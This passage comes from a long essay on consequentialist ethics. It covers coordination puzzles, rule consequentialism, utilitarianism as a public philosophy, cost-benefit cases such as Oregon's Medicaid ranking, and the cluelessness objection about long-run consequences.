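Act utilitarianism allows the better result but does not guarantee it. Whenever a group achieves the best result it can, every member has acted correctly, since otherwise one of them could have improved the result by acting differently. But the group can still miss that result when its members act on probabilities. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so he should push only if *p* is above 0.375. If each thinks there is a 30%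 chance that the other will push, neither pushes, and each sees his doubt confirmed.

Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so perhaps each should assume that the other will do as he does, and push. *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* quotes a passage in which Sidgwick reasons similarly about lies. He thought that if everyone were an enlightened utilitarian, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for similar people to lie in similar circumstances, because the liar would have no reason to expect them to act differently.

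Regan replies that this is common sense, not act utilitarianism, under which Whiff should respond to what Poof actually does. Reasoning from similarity can also mislead. In another of his examples, the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and nothing if neither does. If they have to act alike, both should push, but they would do better if only one did. Two medics who both run to Carla have the same problem.

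An agreement to push would help if people generally kept agreements. If they generally ignore them, Poof has no reason to expect Whiff to keep this one, and Whiff achieves nothing by keeping it if Poof doesn't. Defenders of act utilitarianism often say that each kept promise strengthens the practice of promising. Regan points out that this is true where the practice already exists. Where it doesn't, people will see a single kept promise as an oddity, and everyone can go on breaking promises without violating the act utilitarian standard. A society of act utilitarians can therefore support good institutions it has inherited, but may be unable to establish ones it lacks.

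### Does rule consequentialism do better?

Rule consequentialists say that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind and then shape our practice "immediately by the rule".

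The calculation counts the effects of teaching a code as well as the effects of obeying it. Suppose a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but teaching the demanding code would lose 7 units of good and teaching the simple one would lose 1. The simple code then comes out 1 unit better. Many rule consequentialists count the burden of teaching a code to children who have no moral code yet, not of converting adults, because the difficulty of overcoming a society's prejudices would otherwise be a reason to keep them. Hayek has more trouble condemning a prejudice that fits a society's other rules, because he tests each rule against the rest. If two codes seem equally good, the encyclopedia entry recommends the one closer to conventional morality, because social change often has bad effects that nobody expected. The theory therefore shares some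 of Hayek's caution.

Rule consequentialists have a good answer to Hodgson. In the society they propose, people have learned to tell the truth and keep promises without first calculating the benefit, so others can rely on them. Hooker adds that real people need such habits even more than Hodgson's perfect agents do, because everyone knows that people's calculations favour themselves. If your neighbours would steal from you whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, you would spend much of your time guarding your property.

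The button case is harder. "Push" is the best rule if everyone follows it, but if Poof hasn't accepted the rule and doesn't push, Whiff gets 0 by following it and could have had 6 by not pushing. Changing the rule to "push if the other person will, and otherwise don't" doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because if neither pushes, both have followed the rule and the result is still only 6.

Some rule consequentialists allow for people who don't accept the code. Hooker judges a code by what happens when about 90% of people accept it. Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, defend this approach against Michael Ridge, who would judge codes at every level of acceptance. The buttons show that the choice can matter. Suppose that people who don't accept the rule never push, and that everyone is equally likely to accept it, with probability *a*. The rule "push" then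 produces on average

10*a*² + 6(1 − *a*)²

while "don't push" always produces 6. At 90% acceptance, "push" is worth 8.16 and wins. Averaged over all levels from 0 to 100%, it is worth 5.33 and loses. Neither method guarantees the best result for the particular Whiff and Poof who are sitting at the buttons.

Another objection to the theory's structure, which Smart called "rule worship" and *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* discusses, is that it seems incoherent to value a rule only for the good it does and still follow it when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not have maximising the good as an overriding aim, and may accept the theory because it explains our convictions about right and wrong better than its rivals do. This avoids the contradiction but gives up the simple idea that more good is always better, which attracted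 many people to consequentialism.

Rule consequentialists don't ask people to follow rules whatever the consequences, either. Hooker's best code includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even by lying or breaking promises. The doctor should leave his route if a fire breaks out in the next street, but not because a mother persuades him to. An institution can survive such exceptions if they are rare and most people recognise them, but it is much less likely to survive if officials may decide for themselves that any large enough benefit counts as preventing a disaster.

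### Co-operating with whoever is co-operating

Regan wants a theory that guarantees the best result for any group of people who follow it, whatever everyone else does. He proves that no theory can do this if it only picks out an act for each person to perform. It must also govern how people decide. Under his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results. Each then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how people outside the group will behave.

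If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, each has to find this out, and their best plan is for both to push. If neither pushes, at least one of them has not followed the theory. If Poof is not a co-operator and won't push, the group of co-operators consists of Whiff alone, and he should not push either, which yields 6. The theory therefore succeeds both where act utilitarianism fails and where a fixed rule of pushing fails.

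Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier version of this idea as circular, because nobody can know who is co-operating until the others know whether he is. Regan devotes much of his book to showing that co-operators can identify one another without this circularity. But his proof leaves out any side effects of the decision method, such as time and worry, and he says he is mainly concerned with theory rather than practice.

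The practical difficulty is clearest in a case that Regan takes from Gerald Barnes. A dictator rules 1,000 people. He will fall if 500 of them rise up at once, and he will execute the rebels if fewer do. His secret police arrest anyone who tries to organise a rising. If nobody rebels, every act utilitarian has acted correctly, since no one could have brought him down alone. Co-operative utilitarians would do better if 500 of them could find one another, but the police try to prevent this. In freer countries, people find one another through parties, unions, contracts and published laws. Regan's method therefore works best for people who already have institutions that let them see who else will do their part.

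## Is utilitarianism better suited to governments than to individuals?

Whiff and Poof fail because neither can make the other push. A government can order both to push and fine anyone who refuses. Partly for this reason, some writers think utilitarianism suits officials better than it suits private people. This is the reverse of the thesis that weighing consequences works for small private choices and fails for large public ones.

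### Goodin's case

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), argues that the traits people often criticize in utilitarians, such as being impersonal, calculating and concerned only with results, are faults in a friend or parent but virtues in a public official. Among intimates, he says, it would be hurtful to think that every kind gesture was calculated for its effect. But while a civil servant should feed his own children at home, he must not feed them first when distributing disaster relief. Goodin also considers it irresponsible for an official to act from the heart without asking what will happen.

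Officials also differ from private people in what they know. They choose for people they will never meet, and they know mostly averages about them. Legislators considering a seat belt law can be fairly confident that belts will save many more people than they kill. A few people will burn in their cars because a belt kept them from being thrown clear, but nobody can know in advance who they will be. Laws also have to treat people more alike than they would if lawmakers knew everyone's circumstances. So officials who want to maximise well-being have to do it by choosing general rules.

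Goodin argues that this makes utilitarian officials much less alarming than the utilitarians in philosophers' examples. His answer to the objection about jailing the innocent is close to Rawls's point about "telishment". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crime is worth 10 units to a would-be criminal, a prison sentence is worth −50, and the courts convict three criminals in ten. Crime then has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5, and staying honest is worth 0. If officials also jail 12% of honest people whenever it calms the public, staying honest is worth −6, and crime becomes the better choice. Officials might gain from doing this once, but people can infer a policy from past practice and will adjust to it.

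Another complaint is that utilitarians ask too much of people. If famine relief costs £1 billion and only one million people give, each of them has to give £1,000. A tax on 50 million adults raises the same sum at £20 each. Private utilitarians have to make up for everyone who does nothing, while a government can make everyone contribute.

Goodin thinks that officials can also avoid most of the difficulty of comparing people's utilities by promoting basic interests, such as food and health, which serve nearly everyone whatever else they want. Officials then don't need to know each person's preferences. They still have to decide how much health is worth how much income, though, and Goodin accepts that their calculations will be rough. He cites American research on income support, which found that the programmes reduced the supply of labour by 4.8%, cut poverty by 75% and increased equality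 by 19%. Whether the gains outweigh the lost labour depends on the weights given to each, which he leaves to political debate.

Goodin claims that private people will usually do more good by following rules or cultivating good character, while officials should openly apply the utilitarian standard to the rules they make. In Bales's terms, the criterion is the same for everyone but the decision procedure differs. Goodin can therefore agree with Hare about everyday choices, but he disagrees with critics who think that weighing consequences is a good method in private life and a bad one in government. He does not say that utilitarianism is false in private life. He admits that the theory contains no grounds for limiting its own scope, and that this would be a serious flaw if it were credible only in public affairs.

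### Shorter versions

The economist Scott Sumner makes the same division more bluntly. In a 2014 post on Econlib, he wrote that people are not capable of applying utilitarianism consistently in their personal lives, but that governments can enact utilitarian policies. His one exception was open borders, which he thought would require too much sacrifice from the public. In another post there in 2019, he said that using the theory to guide daily life is like eating soup with a snow shovel. He would use it to argue for carbon taxes, looser zoning and legal drugs. Replying to readers, he asked for one example of a plausible policy that would make the world happier but still be bad.

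That is a reasonable test of the criterion, but it does not show that officials can tell which policies would make the world happier. One reader answered that supporters of every policy ever proposed have claimed it would make the world happier. Sumner said he was asking only about policies that really do, which leaves open how anyone would identify them.

Richard Ngo (2017), in *Utilitarianism and its discontents*, recommends virtues for personal relationships, clear rules for dealings with the rest of society, and consequentialism for high-stakes policy, including the choice of which rules to promote. Breakfast in bed would be spoiled for him if his partner made it for the benefit of society. A society in which everyone could break rules for the sake of good outcomes would split into factions, each sure of its own righteousness. Ngo accepts that nobody can predict the results of large decisions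 precisely, so he relies on cases such as the relief of extreme poverty, where the benefit is so large that the answer is the same under any reasonable definition of happiness. Sen's partial comparability rests on the same reasoning, which works for large choices if the margin of benefit is also large.

The weak point in all three versions is the source of the averages. Legislators can predict the effect of seat belts because thousands of people have crashed with and without them, but they know no more about the effects of an untried constitution than life satisfaction researchers do. The case for utilitarian government is therefore strongest where a policy repeats something people have already done many times.

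### Bailey on institutions

Goodin explains why officials should choose rules by their effects, but people also have to follow those rules. Bailey (1997) builds his theory on this requirement in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*. He imagines two parents, each with four children, when a huge wave comes in. Because of where the children are playing, each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. The table gives how many of the first parent's children survive, then how many of the second's.

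| | Second parent saves own child | Second parent saves the other's children |
|---|---|---|
| First parent saves own child | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
| First parent saves the other's children | 0 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

Each parent saves more of their own children by running to them, whatever the other parent does. If both do so, two children live and six die, although six could have lived. A rule that parents must save the greatest number would probably not help, because few parents would follow it.

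Bailey defines institutions as rules that people keep because each does best by keeping them, given what everyone else is expected to do. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. A law that told everyone to pay income tax but forbade anyone to punish evaders would not be an equilibrium, since many people would stop paying. With inspectors and fines, paying becomes the sensible choice. Likewise, the parents on the beach might do better to hire in advance a lifeguard who would lose her job if she ignored the nearest children.

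Bailey's utilitarian picks the best of the available equilibria rather than designing an ideal society. People inside it get definite responsibilities that they could not work out from the aim of doing the most good. This deals with part of Regan's problem, since people in an institution know what to expect of one another. It does not answer Hayek's objection that nobody can foresee the effects of a whole system of rules. Bailey replies that the work is mostly local and uses new information to improve things at the margin. Everyone may agree, for example, that people have a right not to be assaulted, but someone must still decide how to divide the money between educating potential attackers, catching them and locking them up. He also thinks that a utilitarian will sometimes leave an inferior institution alone because people are too settled in it to change.

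### Government House

Officials who apply a standard the public doesn't share may be tempted to hide it. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that it would be best to keep this opinion "comparatively secret" too. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the passage.

Bernard Williams coined the mocking name "Government House utilitarianism", which recalls the residences of colonial governors. Sen and Williams, in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), describe this outlook as favouring arrangements in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. They think two-level theories like Hare's lead naturally to such arrangements, because somebody has to do the utilitarian reflection while other people hold the simple principles. They also point out that an elite needs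 institutions to find out what people want, and that those institutions will themselves change people's preferences. For example, a ministry that surveyed parents every year about school test scores might teach them to care more about test scores.

Goodin adopts the name "government house utilitarianism" for his own view but drops the secrecy. He argues that rules should be public because people can plan their lives around them only if they know what they are. He concedes that officials might occasionally do more good by breaking a rule in secret, but argues that the practice of keeping secrets is much harder to hide than any single secret, and that if it came out, people would stop trusting any of the rules. Bailey adds that exploiters would find their way into Government House "like ants into a picnic basket", so no sensible public would tolerate such an institution.

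These replies show that secret government usually has bad results. Williams's objection would still apply if the results were good, because the governed would live under a standard that nobody had asked them to accept. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), accept this implication and defend Sidgwick. The economist Bryan Caplan, who opposes their view, quotes their main example in *Singer and the Noble Lie*. A surgeon is operating on the brain of a patient whose organs could save four others, and nobody would suspect anything if the patient died. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that killing the patient would be right, but only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend such acts to others.

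The word "perfect" matters. Suppose that discovery would frighten people away from hospitals and lead to 1,000 deaths. The killing saves four people and kills one, a net gain of three lives, so it does more good than harm only if the chance of discovery is below 0.3%. A surgeon who puts the chance at 0.1% when it is really 0.5% expects a net gain of two lives, but the act loses two on average. She is also a poor judge of the risk because she has already persuaded herself that the act is right, so Smart's worry about biased calculation applies to her too.

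Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves see strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances. In an interview that Caplan reprints in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer says that the attitude of a ruling elite is objectionable, but that secrecy in ethics doesn't have to involve it.

Governments are worse placed than surgeons to meet the condition of perfect secrecy. A ministry has to give orders, keep accounts and brief successors who may belong to a rival party. So, as Goodin says, standing policies on punishment or health care are where a secret morality is least likely to work. His argument is weaker for single decisions in war. Britain kept its reading of German ciphers in the Second World War secret until the 1970s, although thousands of people had known about it.

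### Nagel on ruthlessness

A person doesn't have to be a utilitarian to think that governments should give more weight to results than individuals do. Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, traces both private and public morality to the same two concerns: what will happen, and what one is doing to people. In private life, concern for what one is doing to people limits the pursuit of good results. It also leaves each person free to favour friends and to stop short of doing all the good they could. Institutions have no friends or private lives, so this freedom doesn't apply to them. Public officials should therefore give more weight to results and be more impartial.

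Nagel uses taxation as an example. If a man with an income of $2,000 a year points a gun at a man with an income of $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery, even if the money does more good afterwards. If the government withholds part of the rich man's salary and gives some of it to the poor man as food stamps, Nagel thinks this is legitimate, though the government also backs its demand with force. Similarly, a private person may not force a neighbour to help him fight a gang that is robbing them both, but Nagel thinks that a state may sometimes conscript its citizens to fight.

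Nagel sets limits on the government's pursuit of results. Courts protect individual rights, which leaves the legislature free to concentrate on results. An official who sees only her own office may think that only results count, because others enforce the limits. Nagel also insists that holding office does not excuse anyone. He wrote with the Vietnam War in mind, and he complains that the statesmen responsible for its worst policies went on to run banks and foundations. Officials who order a massacre can be as guilty as private criminals, and they should refuse if their role requires one.

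Nagel offers a useful alternative standard to someone who rejects consequentialism as a theory. He suggests that a policy should be acceptable from each person's standpoint, whereas a utilitarian combines everyone's standpoints into one total. But he concludes that this standard gives consequences a larger role in government than in private life, so he disagrees with the thesis about where consequences should be weighed.

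### Oregon's list

In the late 1980s, the American state of Oregon came unusually close to using a utilitarian sum in public. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, the measure that NICE uses for medicines. When the commission published a draft in May 1990, some of the results astonished people. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed the list in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991, drew attention to these:

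| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 372 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 377 |

Although an ectopic pregnancy or a burst appendix can kill, the ranking is what this measure should give, because all four treatments cost about $120 per quality-adjusted year. For the price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy, the state could cap 105 teeth, and either would gain about 34 quality-adjusted years.

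Hadorn thought the list conflicted with a "rule of rescue", the strong sense that we must save an identifiable person from death if we can. Defenders of cost-effectiveness blamed the data. The commission had used crude figures for costs and for how long benefits last, and small errors could move a treatment far up or down the list. Both explanations are plausible. Better figures would probably have separated appendix surgery from the splints, but the trade-off between one life and many teeth would have remained, because it comes from adding up gains across people.

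The commission then gave up ranking by cost per year gained. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and bring full recovery at the top, and ordered each category mainly by benefit. Commissioners then moved items by hand where the order looked wrong. The 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature voted to pay for the first 587. In 1992 the federal government refused permission, saying that judgements about quality of life could discriminate against disabled people. It approved a revised plan in 1993.

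Goodin could say that the revised list was the better utilitarian policy, because people feel safer when they know that the state will always treat appendicitis, and the original ranking left that reassurance out. But the commissioners changed the list because they saw that it was unacceptable, without estimating the value of reassurance. They used judgements about particular cases to correct the calculation, whereas Goodin had hoped that a public standard would correct such judgements.

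### What happens when officials scale up

The Oregon commission knew roughly what an appendectomy does, but governments often have to predict the effect of something they have not yet done themselves. Earlier research in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when a charity paid for an extra teacher on a short-term contract. When the government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers, Tessa Bold and colleagues arranged a randomised trial within the reform to test whether the charity's results would carry over, published in 2018 as *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*.

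The experiment covered 192 schools across the country. World Vision, an international charity, managed the extra teachers in 64 of them, the Ministry of Education managed them in another 64, and the remaining 64 got none. The teachers' contracts were identical in both groups. Pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, which would lift an average pupil to about the 57th percentile, but did not rise in the ministry's schools.

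Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap between the charity's results and the ministry's. The ministry was slower to hire and pay teachers, and the teachers' union fought the reform and pressed for permanent jobs, so a fixed-term contract with the government was no longer credibly temporary. An analyst who multiplied the charity's result by the number of schools in the country would have wrongly forecast a large gain from the ministry's programme. The officials Goodin describes do know averages, but an average from another organisation's programme may not apply to their own.

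Forecasts for large construction projects go wrong in a more regular way. In a 2002 paper, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2005 they looked at traffic on 210 projects. On 27 railways, passenger numbers averaged 51% below the forecast. On 183 roads, traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast, but half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in either direction.

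Suppose a railway is expected to cost £1 billion and bring benefits of £1.5 billion. With an average overrun, it costs £1.45 billion. If the benefits fall in line with passenger numbers, they come to about £0.73 billion. The project then returns about 50p for every pound spent, instead of the expected £1.50. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester repeated the comparison in 2021 with 2,062 projects from 104 countries. Average costs overran for every type of project, from 24% for roads to 96% for dams.

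Random errors would partly cancel out across so many projects, but these mostly point the same way. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate distortion, because a project with a low forecast cost is more likely to get money. Like Smart's man with the two jobs, the people who make the forecast want a particular answer, and the ministry is no more immune to this than he is. Critics such as Peter Love reply that Flyvbjerg's comparisons start from early estimates, before anyone has settled what to build, so part of the overrun reflects a bigger or better project. This may explain some of the extra cost, but it cannot explain why the trains carried fewer passengers than forecast.

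Flyvbjerg's remedy is to check how far similar past projects exceeded their budgets and raise the estimate accordingly. Guidance for the UK's transport department in 2004 recommended adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. The method is a simple heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense, since it ignores nearly everything about the particular project. Like the prediction about seat belts, it needs a record of similar cases.

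### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

American presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. President Trump's order of 31 January 2025 kept this requirement but added a limit based only on costs. Agencies had to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and to bring the total cost of that year's new rules, after savings from repeals, well below zero. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of harm counts as much against this limit as a useless rule with the same cost. The order also replaced 2023 guidance that had let analysts give extra weight to poorer people's gains with the 2003 version.

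A further order in February 2025 extended White House review to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, so more regulators must now submit their analysis. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency, citing uncertainty, issued a rule on gas turbines without putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Leaving these benefits out has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero.

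British officials still use cost-benefit analysis widely, but the Treasury's 2025 review of its handbook warned against relying too heavily on benefit-cost ratios and promised better guidance on projects meant to transform a place, which the usual methods handle badly. In both countries the analysis informs decisions, and ministers or presidents decide how much it counts. Anyone who wants utilitarian government has to ask, as Bailey does, what would give officeholders a reason to keep doing the analysis honestly.

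### Reform by small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper took officials' ignorance for granted and asked how they could improve things anyway. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contrasts "utopian" engineers, who plan a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" ones, who reform one institution at a time, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. Popper thought that governments should look for the worst evils and reduce them rather than aim at the greatest good. If a piecemeal reform fails, the harm is limited, and people can undo the reform and learn from it. Someone who changes everything at once can't tell which change had which effect.

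The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave similar advice in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), based on watching how administrators work. They can't list every option or rank every value before they act, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and choose again. People who disagree about ultimate aims can still agree on the next step. Two committee members may both vote for more home nursing, one because it is kinder and the other because it is cheaper.

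Popper and Lindblom take a middle position between Goodin and the critic who wants to keep consequences out of institutional design. They accept that nobody can calculate the best society, but they would still judge public policy by its results. Their advice is about method, so both a utilitarian and someone who shares Nagel's standard could follow it. It also fits the evidence from Kenya, where a small step, a trial in 192 schools, revealed a problem in the ministry that no study of the charity could have found.

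Small steps can't produce every improvement, as the example of changing the side of the road showed. Sweden made that change on a Sunday in September 1967, after four years of preparation. Its planners could compare the two complete systems because most of Europe already drove on the right. Some small steps are also hard to undo. A half-built dam has already flooded out some of the people it will displace, and people soon plan their lives around a new benefit.

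Gradual reform also starts from existing institutions, so it tends to favour people those institutions already serve well. Popper's advice to begin with the worst evils partly corrects this, but only if the people who suffer them can make themselves heard. Officials can reverse a mistake only if its effects show up while there is still time. A ministry that changes how schools teach reading will see the test scores within a few years. If it buries toxic waste in a way that leaks after a century, the policy will appear to be working at every early inspection.

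## Can the long-run consequences of a choice be known well enough to guide it?

Officials who bury toxic waste know what could go wrong, and an engineer can estimate how likely a leak is. But for most choices, nobody could list the effects a century later. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that this ignorance is fatal to consequentialism, because the effects we can't foresee are far larger than the ones we can.

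### Who will be born

The argument depends on how easily small events change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The old lady and her helper then reach every later point of their journeys at slightly different times, and so delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. If the timing shifts by even a few seconds, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and the child will be a different person with different descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on the help grows with each generation, and many of them will do more good or harm than the help itself did.

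Lenman called the foreseeable effects of an act "a drop in the ocean" of its real consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* presents an argument against consequentialism based on this claim. When Hitler began the Holocaust, he changed who would be born on an enormous scale. If an act is right only when its total consequences are best, and we know almost nothing about the total, we can't know whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since we do know that he did, the theory must, on this argument, be false.

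G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. The old lady's crossing shows why they don't. Another hope is that the unseen good and bad effects will balance out. Some will, but Greaves points out that the imbalance tends to grow with the number of effects. Toss a coin *n* times, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and the final score will on average be about

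0.8 × √*n*

away from zero, in one direction or the other. That is 8 after 100 tosses and 800 after a million. If the safe crossing is worth 1, a million unseen effects of the same size will almost always outweigh it. The act with the better visible results therefore has the better total results only about half the time.

The MIT notes mention a possible solution: narrowing the meaning of "consequence". We often treat a causal chain as broken when somebody else makes a free choice, so we could say that the Holocaust was not a consequence of anything Hitler's ancestors did. But consequentialists usually care about what will happen, whoever causes it. They think we should relieve a famine whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

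### When the unknown effects cancel

Most consequentialists reply that we should choose by expected value. In Smart's terms, we can know which act is *rational* even when we don't know which is *right*. Greaves defends this reply by arguing that helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and we have no more reason to expect a dictator from one act than from the other. Suppose each has one chance in a billion of producing a dictator who kills ten million people. Each then carries an expected loss of 0.01 lives, so the choice depends only on the old lady's safety.

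Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose we know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. The probability of red is a half if we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but a tenth if we list red and nine other colours.

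Greaves answers that the example refutes only an unrestricted principle. Medical researchers use a version of it when they analyse trials, and anyone who rejected every version would have no reason to trust a doctor's advice about a test result. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly where the principle applies. But for every story in which helping the old lady produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. This seems a good enough reason to treat the two stories alike.

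Lenman also thinks that such tiny reasons, based on the consequences we can foresee, hardly count beside the stakes we can't foresee. *The Cluelessness Objection* replies that saving a life doesn't become less important because other lives are also at stake. In *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown adds the statistical argument that we have good reason to expect certain patterns of action to turn out better, and can recommend them on that basis.

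Not everyone finds such replies reassuring. One reader of the blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) said Lenman's paper was the first thing to threaten his confidence in consequentialism. He saw that giving more weight to the near future would solve the problem, but thought this would be rather selfish.

### Saving a child

Greaves thinks expected value does not solve the problem in what she calls cases of *complex cluelessness*, where we have some reason to expect much better distant effects from one option, some reason to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. The old lady is a case of *simple cluelessness*, since nothing about her crossing gives us reason to expect better distant effects from either option.

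Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Evaluators judge it largely by the deaths of young children it prevents, counting what each child gains from living. But a child who survives adds to the population and may later have children, while parents who expect their children to live may have fewer. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reports that many studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children now makes the population smaller.

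Even if we knew the effect on population, we would not know whether it was good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife, but they also produce more inventions, and larger populations have historically had faster technical progress.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the child's own life be worth 1. If the parents respond by having *f* fewer children, the population changes by 1 − *f*. Let *v* be the value of everything else that follows from having one more person in the world. Then

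total value = 1 + (1 − *f*) × *v*

| | One more person does harm (*v* = −10) | One more person does good (*v* = +10) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents have 0.8 fewer children | −1 | 3 |
| Parents have 1.2 fewer children | 3 | −1 |

We could ignore population if all four combinations were equally likely, because the average would then be 1, but there is no reason to think they are. Two people who have read the same studies may assign them different probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that parents have 0.8 fewer children, and 90% sure that more people would do harm, gets an average of −0.28. Someone who agrees about the parents but is 90% sure that more people would do good gets 2.28.

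The principle of indifference can't settle this, because the arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical. Greaves also mentions the political worry that governments may do less for their citizens' health when foreign charities provide help.

*The Cluelessness Objection* suggests keeping the value at 1 until a sceptic shows how to revise it. It says that someone giving a few hundred dollars can reasonably leave it there, while a funder who directs billions should investigate. This is persuasive when we know nothing about the distant effects. It is weaker here because we have evidence about population, and ignoring population gives the same answer as assuming that its effects are worth nothing. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

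### Beliefs without a single probability

A donor could pick the probabilities that seem best to her and calculate each option's expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. Mogensen thinks it hides how little we know, and represents the donor's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each a reasonable way of assigning probabilities to everything that might happen. The donor has many probability functions because she is unsure what her options will lead to, whereas the woman with the job offer had two utility functions because she was unsure how to value hers.

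Mogensen then applies the *maximality rule*, under which an option is permissible unless another has a higher expected value on every function in the set. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2018 the evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Peter Singer has argued that donors who want to do the most good should prefer saving lives.

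But the effect of bed nets on the far future could outweigh the lives they save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a donation that raised the risk by one part in ten thousand trillion would cancel out a saved life. Nobody knows whether bed nets raise the risk or lower it. Mogensen concludes that, on some reasonable probability estimates, granting a sick child's wish has a higher expected value than buying bed nets, so a donor who cares only about doing good may give to either charity. His argument assumes that distant future lives count as much as present ones, but economists often discount them.

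A third option can make the choice of rule important. Mogensen considers family planning, which would probably do good if a larger population were harmful. Suppose the donor's set contains the two views in the child example, and the same money would have these expected values:

| Where the money goes | If she thinks more people do harm | If she thinks more people do good |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | −0.28 | 2.28 |
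| A wish | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Family planning | 1 | −1 |

Granting a wish is not the best option in either column, but neither alternative beats it in both, so the maximality rule permits it. A stricter rule permits only options that are best in at least one column, so it forbids granting a wish. A pessimistic rule judges each option by its worst column, and it requires granting a wish. Greaves prefers to say that when the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, because this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

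The philosopher Adam Elga identified a drawback of the maximality rule. Suppose a gambler thinks only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others, so the rule permits her to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

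Mogensen claims only that we can't dismiss the rule. He admits that he can't prove that a rational donor's beliefs must be so spread out, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that he never justifies this inclination and that he understates how clueless we are. Mogensen's result depends on how wide the set of probability functions is. If good evidence excluded every function on which saving children does harm on balance, bed nets would beat the wish on all those that remained.

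### How far ahead experts can see

Forecasting records are the most direct evidence of how wide the set should be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes an article in which he and Michael Horowitz wrote that most experts predict events five years ahead only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps".

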